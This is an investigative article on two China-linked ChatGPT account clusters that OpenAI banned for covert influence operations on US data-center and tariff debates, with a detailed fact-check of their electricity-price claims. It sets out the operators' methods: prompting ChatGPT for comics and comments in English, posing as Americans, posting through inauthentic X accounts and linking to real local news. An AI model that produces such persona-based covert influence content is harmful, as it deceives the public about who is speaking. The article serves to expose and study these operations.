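# Tactics of the China-linked ChatGPT clusters that targeted US data-center and tariff debates

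## The two banned clusters and who ran them

"Data Center Bandwagon" and "Tech and Tariffs" are OpenAI's names for two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that the company banned for covert influence operations aimed mainly at Americans. A cluster, in this usage, is a group of accounts that OpenAI judged to be working together, and the people behind the accounts are its operators. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, concluded that both sets of operators were probably in China. Nearly everything publicly known about them goes back to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a short threat report that the company released on 10 June 2026. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.)

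Only Data Center Bandwagon was about data centers, the large computer halls in which companies train and run AI models. Its operators used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips that blamed data centers for rising household electricity bills. Accounts that likely misrepresented who ran them then posted the results on the social network X. The operators of Tech and Tariffs requested comments and political cartoons against President Donald Trump's tariffs and against what they described as an American bid to dominate world technology. AI was one of several topics in that material, along with rare earths, 5G and new energy. OpenAI reported both cases in one document but described no connection between their operators.

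Americans were already arguing about both subjects. Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026) cites a Harvard/MIT poll in which 32% of Americans opposed data centers in their area and 40% supported them, and a March Harris poll in which seven in ten said the tariffs had raised the prices they pay. Raphael Satter of Reuters wrote that more than a dozen states had restricted data-center construction or were considering it. OpenAI had caught Chinese influence operations before, but an official told reporters that this appeared to be the first it had seen using its models on the data-center debate.

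### What an AI company can see

An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a public debate, and it is covert when the people behind it hide who they are. OpenAI has used much the same definition since its early threat reports, looking for attempts to manipulate opinion or political outcomes "without revealing the true identity or intentions of the actors behind them" (Michigan Public, 2024). The definition depends on concealment, so a covert operation can use true statements as well as false ones.

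Ben Nimmo, principal investigator on OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team, compared two similar requests in a talk that OpenAI (2026) posted on 25 June. An American who asks ChatGPT for a tweet supporting a candidate and posts it under their own name has done nothing wrong. It is election interference if someone tied to Chinese law enforcement asks for almost the same tweet and gives it to a fake account posing as an American. The two requests look alike when they reach the model. A rule against political tweets would stop both but would also block many innocent users, so OpenAI relies on investigators to tell them apart by studying how an account behaves over time.

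Investigators at a social network see accounts, logins and finished posts, while OpenAI's investigators see an earlier stage, including the language in which a user asks, the hours they keep, the personas they request and sometimes the office paperwork they want tidied up. Nimmo described a 2024 case in which a single customer had the model adopt a series of personas and write a reply to the same tweet as each one. The replies looked like the work of hundreds of people on the social network, but OpenAI could see that they came through one point of access. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) covered another Chinese case, in which OpenAI said it could not have connected a set of tweets to a set of web articles without seeing how the operators used AI.

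OpenAI's knowledge of the two clusters is limited to what their operators did in ChatGPT and the posts its investigators managed to find on public platforms. The investigators had no direct view of what the operators wrote by hand or with another company's model. OpenAI acknowledged this problem in its February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, which noted that such activity seldom stays on one platform and does not always stay with one AI model.

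### Data Center Bandwagon: a contractor with government clients

OpenAI based its attribution of this cluster on several clues, some stronger than others. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the standard script of mainland China, but repeatedly asked for output in English as well as Chinese and posed as Americans of various backgrounds. They connected through VPNs because OpenAI does not allow access from China. Albert Zhang, an investigator who spoke alongside Nimmo in June, said they were active during Beijing business hours, when most Americans are asleep.

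None of these clues alone would prove that the operators were in China, because Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese and shares Beijing's time zone. But the clues do establish fairly well that people writing as Americans were working in Chinese, during office hours in that time zone.

The operators asked ChatGPT to draft, polish and edit work reports. They also uploaded a separate report on their objectives, their strategies for influencing public opinion and their plans for accounts that platforms would fail to detect. Zhang said the team had indications of a link to a private Chinese technology company, but he did not say what they were. In its written account, OpenAI concluded that the operators were "likely part of a social media operations team" at such a company. Zhang also said the reports the operators were editing suggested that the company's customers were provincial government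 bodies, which he compared to state rather than federal government in the US.

This is a judgement about an employer and its customers. OpenAI did not say that a provincial government had ordered posts about American electricity prices, and it quoted no contract or instruction for them. Its explanation of the motive is also an inference. Zhang pointed to the Chinese Communist Party's latest five-year plan, which made AI a strategic priority, and argued that distrust of US technology companies would slow the building of American AI infrastructure and so give China an advantage. That is plausible, but the objectives that OpenAI reported from the operators' documents are more modest. They were to build credible accounts that last, produce attractive content and reach a wider audience. OpenAI has not published any explanation by the operators of why they picked data centers.

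### The trade in "public opinion guidance"

In China, running fake accounts for provincial governments is an established line of business for private firms. OpenAI described the cluster as consistent with a commercial ecosystem that supports the party-state in "public opinion guidance", and linked to ChinaFile's *Message Control*, an investigation based on some 3,100 procurement notices that Chinese central and local authorities issued between January 2007 and August 2020.

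The notices concern *yuqing* (舆情), usually translated as "public opinion". In official use the word has a more anxious sense, closer to what people are saying about their government. In 2016 the State Council directed government agencies at every level to monitor *yuqing* and respond to it. Officials had personal reasons to comply, since complaints that spread can damage a career. Few agencies could do the work themselves, so they contracted it out. Among the awarded contracts that ChinaFile studied, propaganda departments were the most frequent buyers, followed by the police. Courts, hospitals, tax offices and universities also bought these services.

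Most of the trade is monitoring, which involves software that collects posts, analysts who sort them and early warnings when criticism begins to spread. The active part, "guidance", includes diluting unwelcome talk with other comments, and buyers wanted people and accounts to do this. A hospital in Chengdu asked for a team of at least 50 professional commenters. In 2019, the Beijing High People's Court asked for 10,000 accounts on the microblogging site Weibo and another 20,000 on other Chinese sites, all of which had to look as if they belonged to users around the country. Some buyers wanted to use foreign platforms. The police of Tieling, a small city in the northeast, wanted to comment on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube through thousands of accounts, with some of the commenting automated.

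A procurement notice records what an office wanted to buy, which may be much more than it received or used, and ChinaFile's collection ends well before ChatGPT existed. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), an essay for the German Marshall Fund, covers the years since, drawing on company websites, procurement records and leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing firm in the same business. Ohlberg found many vendors competing for local contracts, with no dominant supplier, and a growing number of local authorities wanting Western platforms included. The firms still depend on human operators assisted by software. Their work abroad has been hampered by a shortage of staff who write foreign languages well, which Ohlberg expects generative AI to ease. Data Center Bandwagon's operators used ChatGPT this way, typing in Chinese and asking for English.

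Data Center Bandwagon's comic strips about American power prices are not an obvious purchase for a Chinese province. ChinaFile found that agencies outside the propaganda system cared mostly about what people were saying about them. Ohlberg gives two reasons why the industry's clients look abroad at all. Chinese citizens and emigrants use Western platforms, where trouble for a local government can start, and Beijing sees those platforms as a place to compete with the West, a motive Ohlberg associates with military and state security units in particular. Data Center Bandwagon also targeted overseas Chinese, including dissidents, which is ordinary business for such a contractor. As for the comic strips, perhaps a client wanted to please the central government, or the company had other customers, or it was trying out something it hoped to sell. OpenAI's published evidence does not show which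 explanation is right.

### Tech and Tariffs: police vocabulary and a "water army"

The operators of Tech and Tariffs also wrote in Simplified Chinese, connected through VPNs, and had ChatGPT edit work reports. For this cluster, however, OpenAI did not name a type of employer. It relied on the operators' choice of words and subjects.

OpenAI wrote that the users' prompts repeatedly used terms consistent with people associated with China's public security system. The users asked ChatGPT to assess the public-opinion risk in protests, school-bullying incidents, crowd movements in Shanghai, incidents involving the police, traffic enforcement and petitioning (the Chinese practice of taking a grievance to higher authorities). One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army" (水军), a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism or trolling, and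 told ChatGPT to produce content that would benefit the PRC. OpenAI concluded that the accounts were likely supporting activities aligned with the interests of the Chinese Communist Party, but it "could not establish the operators' precise institutional affiliation".

That caution looks right, and ChinaFile's material also supports it. Police forces are among the main customers of the opinion industry, and their contractors write about the same subjects as officers. Fuzhou's propaganda department wanted a supplier to monitor topics including demonstrations, petitioning and traffic management. The Beijing traffic police wanted 10 to 15 bulletins a day on sensitive opinion from outside analysts. A person who asks ChatGPT for a risk assessment of traffic enforcement might therefore be a police officer or an employee of a company that sells such assessments to the police. Either could use the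 term "water army", which describes a method, so it does not help to tell them apart.

There are precedents for direct police involvement. OpenAI's February report described an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement who tried to plan "cyber special operations" with ChatGPT. Zhang also recalled that the FBI had attributed Spamouflage, a large and long-running network of pro-China accounts, to Chinese law enforcement. These cases make a police connection easier to believe, but they are not evidence about these particular accounts.

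OpenAI found one overlap with an operation it already knew. An X account that posted one of the cluster's Trump cartoons had also posted images of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, that had earlier appeared on accounts belonging to "Nine-emdash Line", a Chinese operation that OpenAI had exposed in October 2025. The company called this insufficient to establish a connection. Accounts of this sort freely copy from one another, so a shared image is weak evidence that the people behind them work for the same employer.

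OpenAI's attribution is stronger for Data Center Bandwagon than for Tech and Tariffs. It attributed the first campaign to a type of company working for a type of client, but the second only to a country and a professional milieu. Business Insider's *OpenAI Suspects China-Linked Campaign Tried to Sway Data Center Debate* (2026) reported that OpenAI had been unable to link Tech and Tariffs to any particular entity in China.

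### Dates, gaps and the embassy's reply

Tech and Tariffs seems to have come first. Business Insider dated the cluster's posts to around October 2025, when Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. OpenAI commented on the timing of a related effort on X, in which likely inauthentic accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT had exposed their data. It said it had noticed these accounts from late 2025 onwards, and that the effort followed the Chinese Communist Party's Fourth Plenary Session, which closed on 23 October.

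The dates of Data Center Bandwagon are less precise. Nimmo told reporters it ran from roughly late 2025 into early 2026, but Zhang said two weeks later that it began in early 2026. OpenAI did not say when it banned either cluster.

OpenAI made the findings public in its report on 10 June. It later put each case on its own page, *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) and *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026). Both pages are dated 1 June, nine days before the report, even though OpenAI labels them as reprints from it. The earlier date probably stands for the month.

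OpenAI's report does not give the number of ChatGPT accounts banned, although some websites wrote of "hundreds", and it does not name the technology company. It paraphrases the prompts, quoting only a few phrases, and shows screenshots of some posts on X without listing the accounts that posted them. There can be good reasons to withhold such details, since a full list of clues would teach the next operators what to avoid, but without them outsiders cannot repeat the attribution. They can judge whether OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, and on the whole it is, but the case against the contractor rests mostly on work reports held by OpenAI, which has its own interest in data centers. X might have been able to confirm part of the story, but its owner, xAI, did not answer Satter's request for comment.

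The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that it had not seen the research but rejected "groundless attacks or smears" on China. It added that China wants AI to benefit everyone, but did not address the contractor, the provincial clients or the accounts.

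## How the data-center posts and comic strips were made

OpenAI described one of Data Center Bandwagon's requests in enough detail to trace most of its path from a local news story to a post on X. The cluster's operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction prices, based on reporting from what OpenAI called "a legitimate regional paper". A grid operator balances supply and demand on a region's high-voltage network. In a capacity auction, it pays power suppliers in advance to be available when demand peaks, and customers eventually pay for this through their bills.

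Nimmo told reporters that the operators latched onto news stories about data centers and then used ChatGPT to generate critical posts, according to *OpenAI says a suspected China-linked influence operation tried to sway the debate* (2026), Business News Orange County's copy of a Business Insider article.

### The news story behind the strips

OpenAI named neither the paper nor the grid operator. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans China-linked ChatGPT accounts that amplified US data center electricity price* (2026) connected the request to PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for more than 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Later evidence supports this. In late August 2026, X published screenshots of posts from what it called suspected Chinese inauthentic accounts (accounts that misrepresent who runs them). TechSpot (2026) noticed that at least two of the images had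 already appeared in OpenAI's June report. Darren Linvill, who studies online disinformation at Clemson University, then searched an archive of suspended X accounts for more posts with the same hashtag. He found that several linked to local coverage of PJM's auction for the year beginning in June 2027, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. All the posts dated from January.

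After X's disclosure, Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Fake Accounts Push Anti-Data Center Drive* (2026) reported that one of the articles the accounts promoted came from the Southern Maryland Chronicle, a local news website. This was most likely *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025), published on 29 December, twelve days after PJM announced the auction results. The price had reached the maximum that federal regulators allowed, $333.44 per megawatt of capacity per day. PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by about 5,250 megawatts since the previous auction, and data centers accounted for nearly 5,100 of them. The Chronicle also told readers that capacity charges form part of their electricity bills and that higher auction prices typically push rates up.

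The operators' instructions followed much the same order. They told ChatGPT to treat rising capacity prices as a consequence of peak demand, to attribute the new demand to data centers and "AI applications", and to argue that ordinary households ended up paying. The Chronicle had used similar wording, blaming "data centers and artificial intelligence applications". These similarities suggest, but don't prove, that the operators used the Chronicle article. Other local outlets covered the same auction and may have worked from the same PJM announcement, and OpenAI has not confirmed which article the operators used.

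If their source was the Chronicle's article, the operators left out a good deal of it. The article also quoted Gene Yaw, a Pennsylvania state senator, who blamed policies that retired power plants without adequate replacements. Two associations of power producers complained of delays in permits and siting. The article added that the exact effect on bills depends on how each utility sets its rates and how the state oversees it. The operators wanted a single chain of cause and effect from data center to household bill, and they specified each step.

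### Comments, strips and edited pictures

The requests produced short comments and images, both in English. The comic strips attracted most of the press attention. *OpenAI says China-based actors stoking opposition to AI data centres*, an Al Jazeera report, describes one in which a businessman chews a cigar and holds bags marked with dollar signs while a family reacts in shock to its electricity bill. Fox Business' *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (2026) quotes a strip from X's August screenshots, which was titled, in capitals, "Data centers get subsidized while we foot the bill!" and had the line "Electricity ratepayers get stuck with the cost!" at the bottom.

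The operators made other images with less work by having ChatGPT add text to generic pictures of the electricity market. The added text turned the pictures into support for a story about ordinary people subsidizing AI infrastructure. OpenAI published one edited image beside the original, a plain picture of a data center. An account that OpenAI judged likely to be inauthentic had posted the edited version on X.

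Household costs were the main theme but perhaps not the only one. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, wrote in *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) that some of the content warned of an overloaded grid and blackouts. OpenAI's written account does not mention blackouts, although X referred in August to claims that data centers were straining the grid.

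The accounts posted this material on X alongside links to genuine news stories. OpenAI's evidence for this step is good, because its investigators could match a ChatGPT account's output with text and images publicly visible on X. Their view that the X accounts were inauthentic is a judgement, and OpenAI worded it as one. The strips may also give a misleading idea of what the campaign usually looked like. The posts that Linvill recovered were mostly links, and only some carried cartoons, so a person who came across one of these accounts would often have seen little more than a shared local news story.

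OpenAI listed three of the hashtags, #capacityauction, #datacentersuccess and #datacenters. They are strange choices for a campaign meant to turn a wide public against data centers, since none of them mentions bills, prices or families. "Capacity auction" is a power-industry term that somebody upset about an electricity bill is unlikely to search for. #datacentersuccess sounds like a slogan for the companies that the strips attacked. #datacenters is a phrase ordinary people use, but it is neutral and would suit an equipment supplier just as well.

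OpenAI did not say whether the operators picked the hashtags or ChatGPT suggested them. The hashtags look like labels for the subject of the linked articles, chosen by someone who knew little about where angry customers gather online. Because #capacityauction is obscure, Linvill's search for it returned only 90 posts, few enough to go through one by one.

### Did a strip imitate a Maryland news outlet?

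In a 9 July article, whose opening paragraphs appear in Slashdot's *China, Russia and Others Seek To Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*, The New York Times wrote that people in China had used ChatGPT to create a strip "made to look as if" a Maryland news outlet had published it. OpenAI's report, by contrast, mentions only strips based on a regional paper's reporting. The strip in the Times article showed a tycoon smoking a cigar and clutching bags of cash, so it is probably the one that Al Jazeera described.

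Anyone may draw a cartoon about a news story and post it with a link. If the operators did this, their deception would be pretending to be Americans. Attributing the cartoon to a newspaper that never printed it would be a further deception, and the newspaper would be one of the victims.

Neither OpenAI nor the opening of the Times article names the outlet. The Southern Maryland Chronicle fits the description, but the Free Beacon reported only that the accounts had amplified a Chronicle article, not that any strip had copied the site's name or design. David Higgins II, the Chronicle's owner and publisher, told the Free Beacon that the site had not paid for or authorized the promotion and had "no relationship with those accounts." He was talking about the sharing of the site's articles and did not mention a counterfeit cartoon.

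Both descriptions of the strip could be right. The operators may have asked for a false masthead, and OpenAI may have left this out of a short summary. Or they may have asked only for a strip based on an article, and ChatGPT may have added the outlet's name as a heading or credit. The Times's description of the finished strip does not show what the operators requested. Until OpenAI publishes the prompt, deliberate imitation is only a plausible reading of the image.

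### Joining an argument that was already under way

OpenAI chose the word "bandwagon" because the operators had joined a dispute that Americans had started. "The debate existed already," Nimmo told reporters, according to Axios, and the company had found an operation "trying to interfere in it". Polls support him. A University of Pennsylvania survey in early August 2026 found 61% of respondents opposed to new data centers in their area, 12 points more than in February and March, according to TNW. Roughly half the public was therefore opposed within weeks of the January posts, which hardly anyone saw. Gallup found 71% opposed, a figure NPR cites in WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*.

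Because the operators linked to real news, a suspicious reader who clicked would find a genuine article about a real auction, with figures that seemed to support the comment. The operators did not need to build a fake news site or invent a scandal that a fact-checker could debunk. An account that shares local news about power prices also looks like it belongs to someone who lives nearby and pays a power bill there.

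The links also made it harder to object to the posts' content. When X disclosed the accounts in August, it called the debate legitimate and, as TNW pointed out, did not describe any of the claims as false. X objected to the accounts because they had broken its authenticity rules.

An operation that exploits an existing grievance does not have to persuade people to care. McKenzie Sadeghi, an analyst at the threat-intelligence company Alethea, told the Times that data centers suit this kind of exploitation because they are a local issue in all 50 states and are constantly in the news. The subject also connects easily with older complaints about taxes and "selling America". Every new auction or planning dispute gives a foreign operator new material that has already been reported in English.

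Exploiting an existing dispute is an old tactic. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, Renée DiResta, who studied such operations for years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, compares the data-center posts with Russian trolls' use of the Black Lives Matter debates. She thinks China is "leveraging" existing opposition to data centers, as Russia did with the American conflict over race and policing. In a closer precedent from 2022, according to FDD, covert Chinese accounts posed as Texans to encourage opposition to rare-earth processing plants in Texas and Oklahoma. As with data centers, the operators took up a local objection to an industrial site in a sector where China competes with the United States.

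People who study these campaigns disagree somewhat about what the operators hope to gain. Jessica Brandt, an intelligence official in the Biden administration, told the Times that America's adversaries want to weaken it from within by deepening its divisions (quoted in Steidler, *China, Russia and Others Seek to Inflame Debate Over AI Data Centers*). That fits the strips only loosely, because they set families against rich companies and, in the examples the press described, did not set one group of voters against another. Zhang's explanation, that distrust of technology companies would slow American construction, fits them better, although neither account comes from the operators.

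Some researchers have also suggested that an operation can appear more effective when it attaches itself to a movement that is growing anyway, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: 'Likely' Chinese influence operation tried to use ChatGPT*. This would matter to a contractor with government clients. Its staff could report that they had posted against data centers in January and that opposition had risen by summer, and a client might not ask whether the posts had caused the rise. OpenAI published no report in which the operators made such a claim, so this is only a possible incentive.

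The work was unimpressive. Derek Johnson of CyberScoop wrote that some images used by Chinese operators look clunky or put their message too directly, and that they show a poor grasp of English and of what spreads online. His criticism is of Chinese operations in general and only partly fits the strip that Fox Business transcribed. The strip's English is correct, but the line at the bottom repeats the title in slightly stiffer words, both end in exclamation marks, and the message is stated outright. The cigar and money bags in the other description are just as obvious, since cartoonists have drawn capitalists with them for more than a century. DiResta was not surprised, having seen mostly "mediocre content" from Chinese operations over the past seven years.

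Bluntness would not have given the operators away, however, because plenty of sincere political cartoons are equally crude. Nor could X users have told from the drawing alone that it had been requested in Chinese. The tactic itself had a more serious weakness. TechSpot called the effort a waste of time because the operators were trying to convince people of something they already believed. A stranger's cartoon about high bills also had to compete with everything real customers, reporters and politicians were publishing on the subject, and it added no facts to the linked article.

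## The claim about electricity bills and how far it is true

The operators linked peak demand and rising capacity prices to data centers and AI, and then to household bills. OpenAI reported this argument without saying whether it was true. The recovered posts were about PJM's auction, and PJM publishes enough information to check each step.

### One price for every seller

Sellers in PJM's capacity auction include power plant owners and companies whose customers agree to use less power when demand peaks. Energy Central explains that PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, then increasingly expensive ones until it has enough capacity for the forecast peak and a reserve. Every successful seller receives the price of the last offer accepted, even if it asked for less.

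This rule can make a small amount of extra demand very expensive. Suppose a buyer has 100 units at a final price of $100 each and needs five more, which sellers will supply only at $150 each. The buyer must now pay $150 for all 105, so the total rises from $10,000 to $15,750. Of that $5,750 increase, $750 pays for the five extra units and $5,000 goes to sellers who would have accepted $100 each.

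In December 2025, PJM (2025) announced that the auction behind the posts had secured 134,479 megawatts at the capped price of $333.44 per megawatt-day. Even counting the capacity that some utilities arrange outside the auction, the region was 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability target, a gap PJM later put at 6,517. PJM still had a reserve of 14.8% over the forecast peak, against a target of 20%, so the shortfall does not mean there will be blackouts. Data centers accounted for 97% of the rise in forecast peak demand since the previous auction.

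The argument holds up well so far, except that the price had barely risen. The previous auction had also ended at the cap, which was then $329.17, and the $4.27 increase had nothing to do with data centers. PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025) gives the underlying cap as $256.75 per megawatt of a plant's nominal size. PJM divides this by a reference plant's reliability factor to get a price for dependable capacity. Langbein's PJM presentation, *27/28 BRA Results* (2025), shows that the factor fell from 78% to 77% between the two auctions. That change raised the cap from $329.17 ($256.75 ÷ 0.78) to $333.44 ($256.75 ÷ 0.77).

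Because the auction price had already reached its cap, more demand could only deepen the shortage. When PJM simulated the same auction without the cap, the price was $529.80 in most of the region. The steep increase had come earlier, from $28.92 for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next year.

In July, after the campaign, PJM (2026) announced that its next auction had also ended at the price cap, which was slightly lower at $325, and had left the region 6,831 megawatts short. Utility Dive reported PJM's estimate that the price would have been nearly $555 without the cap.

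### What the market monitor compared

The *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) estimates how much data centers added to the auction's cost. It was written by Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets and reports to federal regulators. The company removed data centers from the peak forecast, both those already running and those PJM expected, and calculated what the auction would have cost without them.

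The auction cost $16.4 billion. Without data centers it would have cost about $9.9 billion, so the monitor attributed the remaining $6.5 billion to them. News reports usually give that $6.5 billion as 40% of the actual cost, while the monitor gives it as a 65.5% increase over the cost without data centers.

| Year beginning | Price per megawatt-day | Total cost | Part that Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centers |
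|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| June 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| June 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| June 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, gave Utility Dive the last of these estimates. He also gave a total of $29.4 billion for the four auctions, or 46% of everything PJM's buyers committed to pay. The data centers' part shrank each year even as PJM expected more of them. The cap probably explains much of this, because it limits how far any new demand can raise the total.

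Most of the demand behind these figures did not exist yet. The January edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) lists 17,071 megawatts of data-center demand in the forecast for the December auction, including 13,018 megawatts beyond what existing data centers used. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion related to data centers that nobody had built. Some of them may open late or never open. PJM's Stu Bresler said after the auction that the next forecast could be significantly lower, partly because PJM was checking developers' plans more strictly. A commentary in RTO Insider concluded that if the forecast is wrong, everybody else pays for a "mirage". The operators' phrase "new demand" does not make clear that most of this demand was only forecast, although households might be angrier about paying for data centers that are never built.

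Like any counterfactual, the estimate is also limited because other things might have changed too. If nobody had expected data centers, plant owners might have closed more plants or planned fewer new ones, and the price might not have stayed so low. The monitor accepted part of this point, writing in a passage quoted by RTO Insider that supply and demand might have become tight eventually, but slowly enough for the market to respond. The shares of the other causes also need not add up to the remaining 60%. In a tight market, removing data centers would lower the price, but so would adding a few large power plants, and the two savings, calculated separately, could add up to more than the whole increase. The monitor has run several such comparisons on a single auction, and Monitoring Analytics' *Analysis of the 2025/2026 RPM Base Residual Auction Part B* (2024) contains the second set for the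 auction held in July 2024.

Despite these reservations, the evidence for the operators' second step is strong. Monitoring Analytics is a persistent critic of PJM, but both blame data centers for the shortage. Bresler said the December result "leaves no doubt" that demand from data centers was outstripping new supply. The operators' reference to AI is less well supported, because PJM and the monitor count all data centers together, including those that store files or run ordinary websites, and the auction figures do not show how much of the growth is due to AI.

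### From the auction to a household bill

PJM bills the utilities and retail companies that supply households, not the households themselves, and those companies recover the money through their rates. For a business customer, the calculation can be direct. NRG (2026), a power supplier, multiplies the capacity rate for the customer's area by the customer's contribution to peak demand. Households more often pay a rate per kilowatt-hour that includes the capacity cost.

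Suppose a home adds 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) to demand when the grid is at its peak, perhaps because the air conditioner is running on a hot afternoon. At $333.44 per megawatt per day, that costs $1.00 a day, or about $365 a year. If 40% of that is due to data centers, in line with the monitor's estimate, they add roughly $145 a year, or $12 a month.

This illustrative figure is probably a little high. According to Langbein's figures, PJM required 0.926 megawatts of dependable capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak, which lowers the daily cost to about 93 cents. A utility that owns power plants or has signed long-term contracts may pay little or none of the auction price, and PJM warns that the $16.4 billion is not the total customers will pay. State regulators and existing contracts affect how much reaches the bill, and when. Still, the third step is broadly right. The Philadelphia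 Inquirer (2026) describes PJM as effectively setting a significant portion of retail rates, over which state governors have little control.

The posts were most misleading about timing. The $333.44 price applies from 1 June 2027, about seventeen months after the January posts, so it could not yet have appeared on anyone's bill. A comic strip of a family recoiling from its electricity bill implied that the price was already in effect.

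But an earlier auction had already raised capacity costs. In January 2026 the price in force across most of PJM was $269.92 per megawatt-day. For the same home with 3 kilowatts of peak demand, that is about 81 cents a day or $296 a year, compared with 9 cents a day or $32 a year before June 2025. The monitor attributes well over half the cost of that earlier auction to data centers. Someone in the region who complained in January that data centers were raising power bills therefore had a good case based on the earlier auction, though not on the one in the news.

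### Gas, a winter storm and slow construction

Capacity is one component of the wholesale cost of power, and not the largest. According to the monitor's 2025 report, the total cost was $82.67 per megawatt-hour, up from $55.52 the year before. Energy, meaning the electricity itself, accounted for $16.69 of that increase and capacity for $9.48. Fuel and related supplies accounted for 58.5% of the rise in energy prices, and natural gas was the main fuel involved. Gas is therefore at least as fair an explanation as data centers for a jump in a household's 2025 bill.

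January 2026, the month of the recovered posts, is an even clearer case. Winter Storm Fern struck the region in the last week. The August edition of Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026) gives an average wholesale cost of $191.00 per megawatt-hour for the month, more than twice December's. Capacity accounted for $15.90, about 8% of the total. The spike had much more to do with cold weather and gas than with any capacity auction, though such increases can take months to reach customers on fixed rates.

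The largest contributor to higher energy prices in the first half of 2026 was the transmission constraint penalty factor, which accounted for 45% of the increase. Fuel accounted for another 35%. When a power line reaches its limit and no nearby plant can relieve it, PJM's software can put a penalty into the electricity price, by default $2,000 per megawatt-hour. PJM often triggers the penalty by setting the line's limit about 5% below its rating. Monitoring Analytics considers most of these reductions unjustified.

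The monitor calculated that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour through the capacity market in the first seven months of 2026, or 9% of the total wholesale cost of $116.53. This is probably the fairest single figure for judging the campaign's argument as it applied to that year. It may understate the full effect of data centers because it leaves out what they add to energy and transmission costs, which the monitor also expects to rise. The 9% is too high as a share of a household's bill, which also covers local poles and wires.

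The supply of power plants also matters. PJM's December auction attracted only 774 megawatts from new plants and upgrades to old ones. Developers of another 57,000 megawatts had finished PJM's studies and were free to build, but local opposition, permits, equipment shortages or financing had delayed many of them. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), from New Jersey's utility regulator, adds that investors hesitate because they cannot tell how much data-center demand will materialize or how PJM will change its rules. PJM also changed how it credits plants for reliability, starting with the auction for 2025/26, and warns that this makes comparisons with earlier years difficult. The jump from $28.92 to $269.92 therefore does not measure demand alone.

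Data centers were still partly responsible for the shortage, because a shortage depends on both demand and supply, and they accounted for nearly all the growth in demand. But anyone trying to explain a bill rather than just assign blame would also have had to mention gas, the weather and the power plants that developers had not built.

### Where new demand can lower rates

The campaign's argument would be wrong in some other places. A power system has large fixed costs, which customers must cover however much electricity they use. If the system has spare capacity, a big new customer helps cover those costs, so everyone else's share falls.

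PJM's total transmission charges rose by 8% in 2025, from $13.9 billion to $15.0 billion, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026). Consumption rose by 3.4%, so the charge per megawatt-hour rose by only 4.5%, to $18.53. If consumption had stayed at the previous year's level, the same total would have come to about $19.16 per megawatt-hour. The saving is small, and it shrinks or disappears if the utilities built some of the new lines for data centers.

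The effect on bills also depends on spare capacity. In PJM's auction for 2024/25, sellers offered about 8,500 megawatts more than PJM bought, at a price of $28.92. A data center that connected under those conditions could use existing plants without raising the price much. Three years later, almost every available plant had sold its capacity, and new demand raised costs for everyone.

The outcome also depends on the tariff, the schedule of charges and conditions that a utility sets for each kind of customer. If a data center must pay for its own power line, and must keep paying even if it uses less electricity than planned, other customers have some protection. If the utility spreads those costs over all its customers, households bear part of the cost and risk. Monitoring Analytics wants large data centers to provide their own new power plants, under contracts that don't involve other customers.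 It notes that a March 2026 White House pledge and a statement of principles from the governors of PJM's states both call for data centers to bear their own costs. PJM has said it would allocate the cost of an emergency purchase of new capacity "consistent with state preferences", so neighboring states could treat their households differently.

The strip accused data centers of being subsidized. Strictly speaking, they are not subsidized in the capacity market. They pay for capacity as other customers do, and the extra money goes to the owners of power plants. The complaint is reasonable in a looser sense, because households pay more when data centers arrive and carry some of the risk if they never do. Monitoring Analytics objected to treating other customers as "a free source of insurance for data centers".

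### A fair complaint from a false customer

A Maryland resident could have posted the same argument in good faith. A fact-checker would have found it mostly sound for the PJM region, though it gave the wrong date and left out several causes. OpenAI objected to the concealment, regardless of whether the figures were accurate.

The disguise also introduced a falsehood. "We foot the bill" implies that the speaker is a customer paying for electricity, and readers give it weight because they take it as firsthand testimony. The operators, who were probably in China, were not PJM customers. Several such accounts together would also misrepresent how many people were complaining.

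The false personas hid the source of the argument, which removed a reason for readers to check the figures and to wonder why someone in China had picked this cause of high bills and left out the others. A reader who knew the source could still have accepted the argument after checking the figures, because the capacity price was the same whoever cited it.

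## Cartoons, comments and false breach claims in the Tech and Tariffs campaign

The operators of the Tech and Tariffs cluster mostly asked ChatGPT for short English comments and cartoons, which probably inauthentic accounts then posted on X. According to OpenAI, their most distinctive theme was technological competition between the US and China, which they linked to tariffs, AI, 5G mobile networks, new energy, industrial resilience and rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and weapons. Their main claim was that the United States wanted to dominate world technology and write its rules. Published figures can't settle that claim because it is about motives.

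This argument was further from everyday concerns than the one about electricity bills. Most Americans who disliked the tariffs complained about prices, while the operators, based on OpenAI's description of their requests, were more interested in rivalry between countries. Someone annoyed by the price of a washing machine would not necessarily care who sets 5G standards.

### Trump alone in the picture

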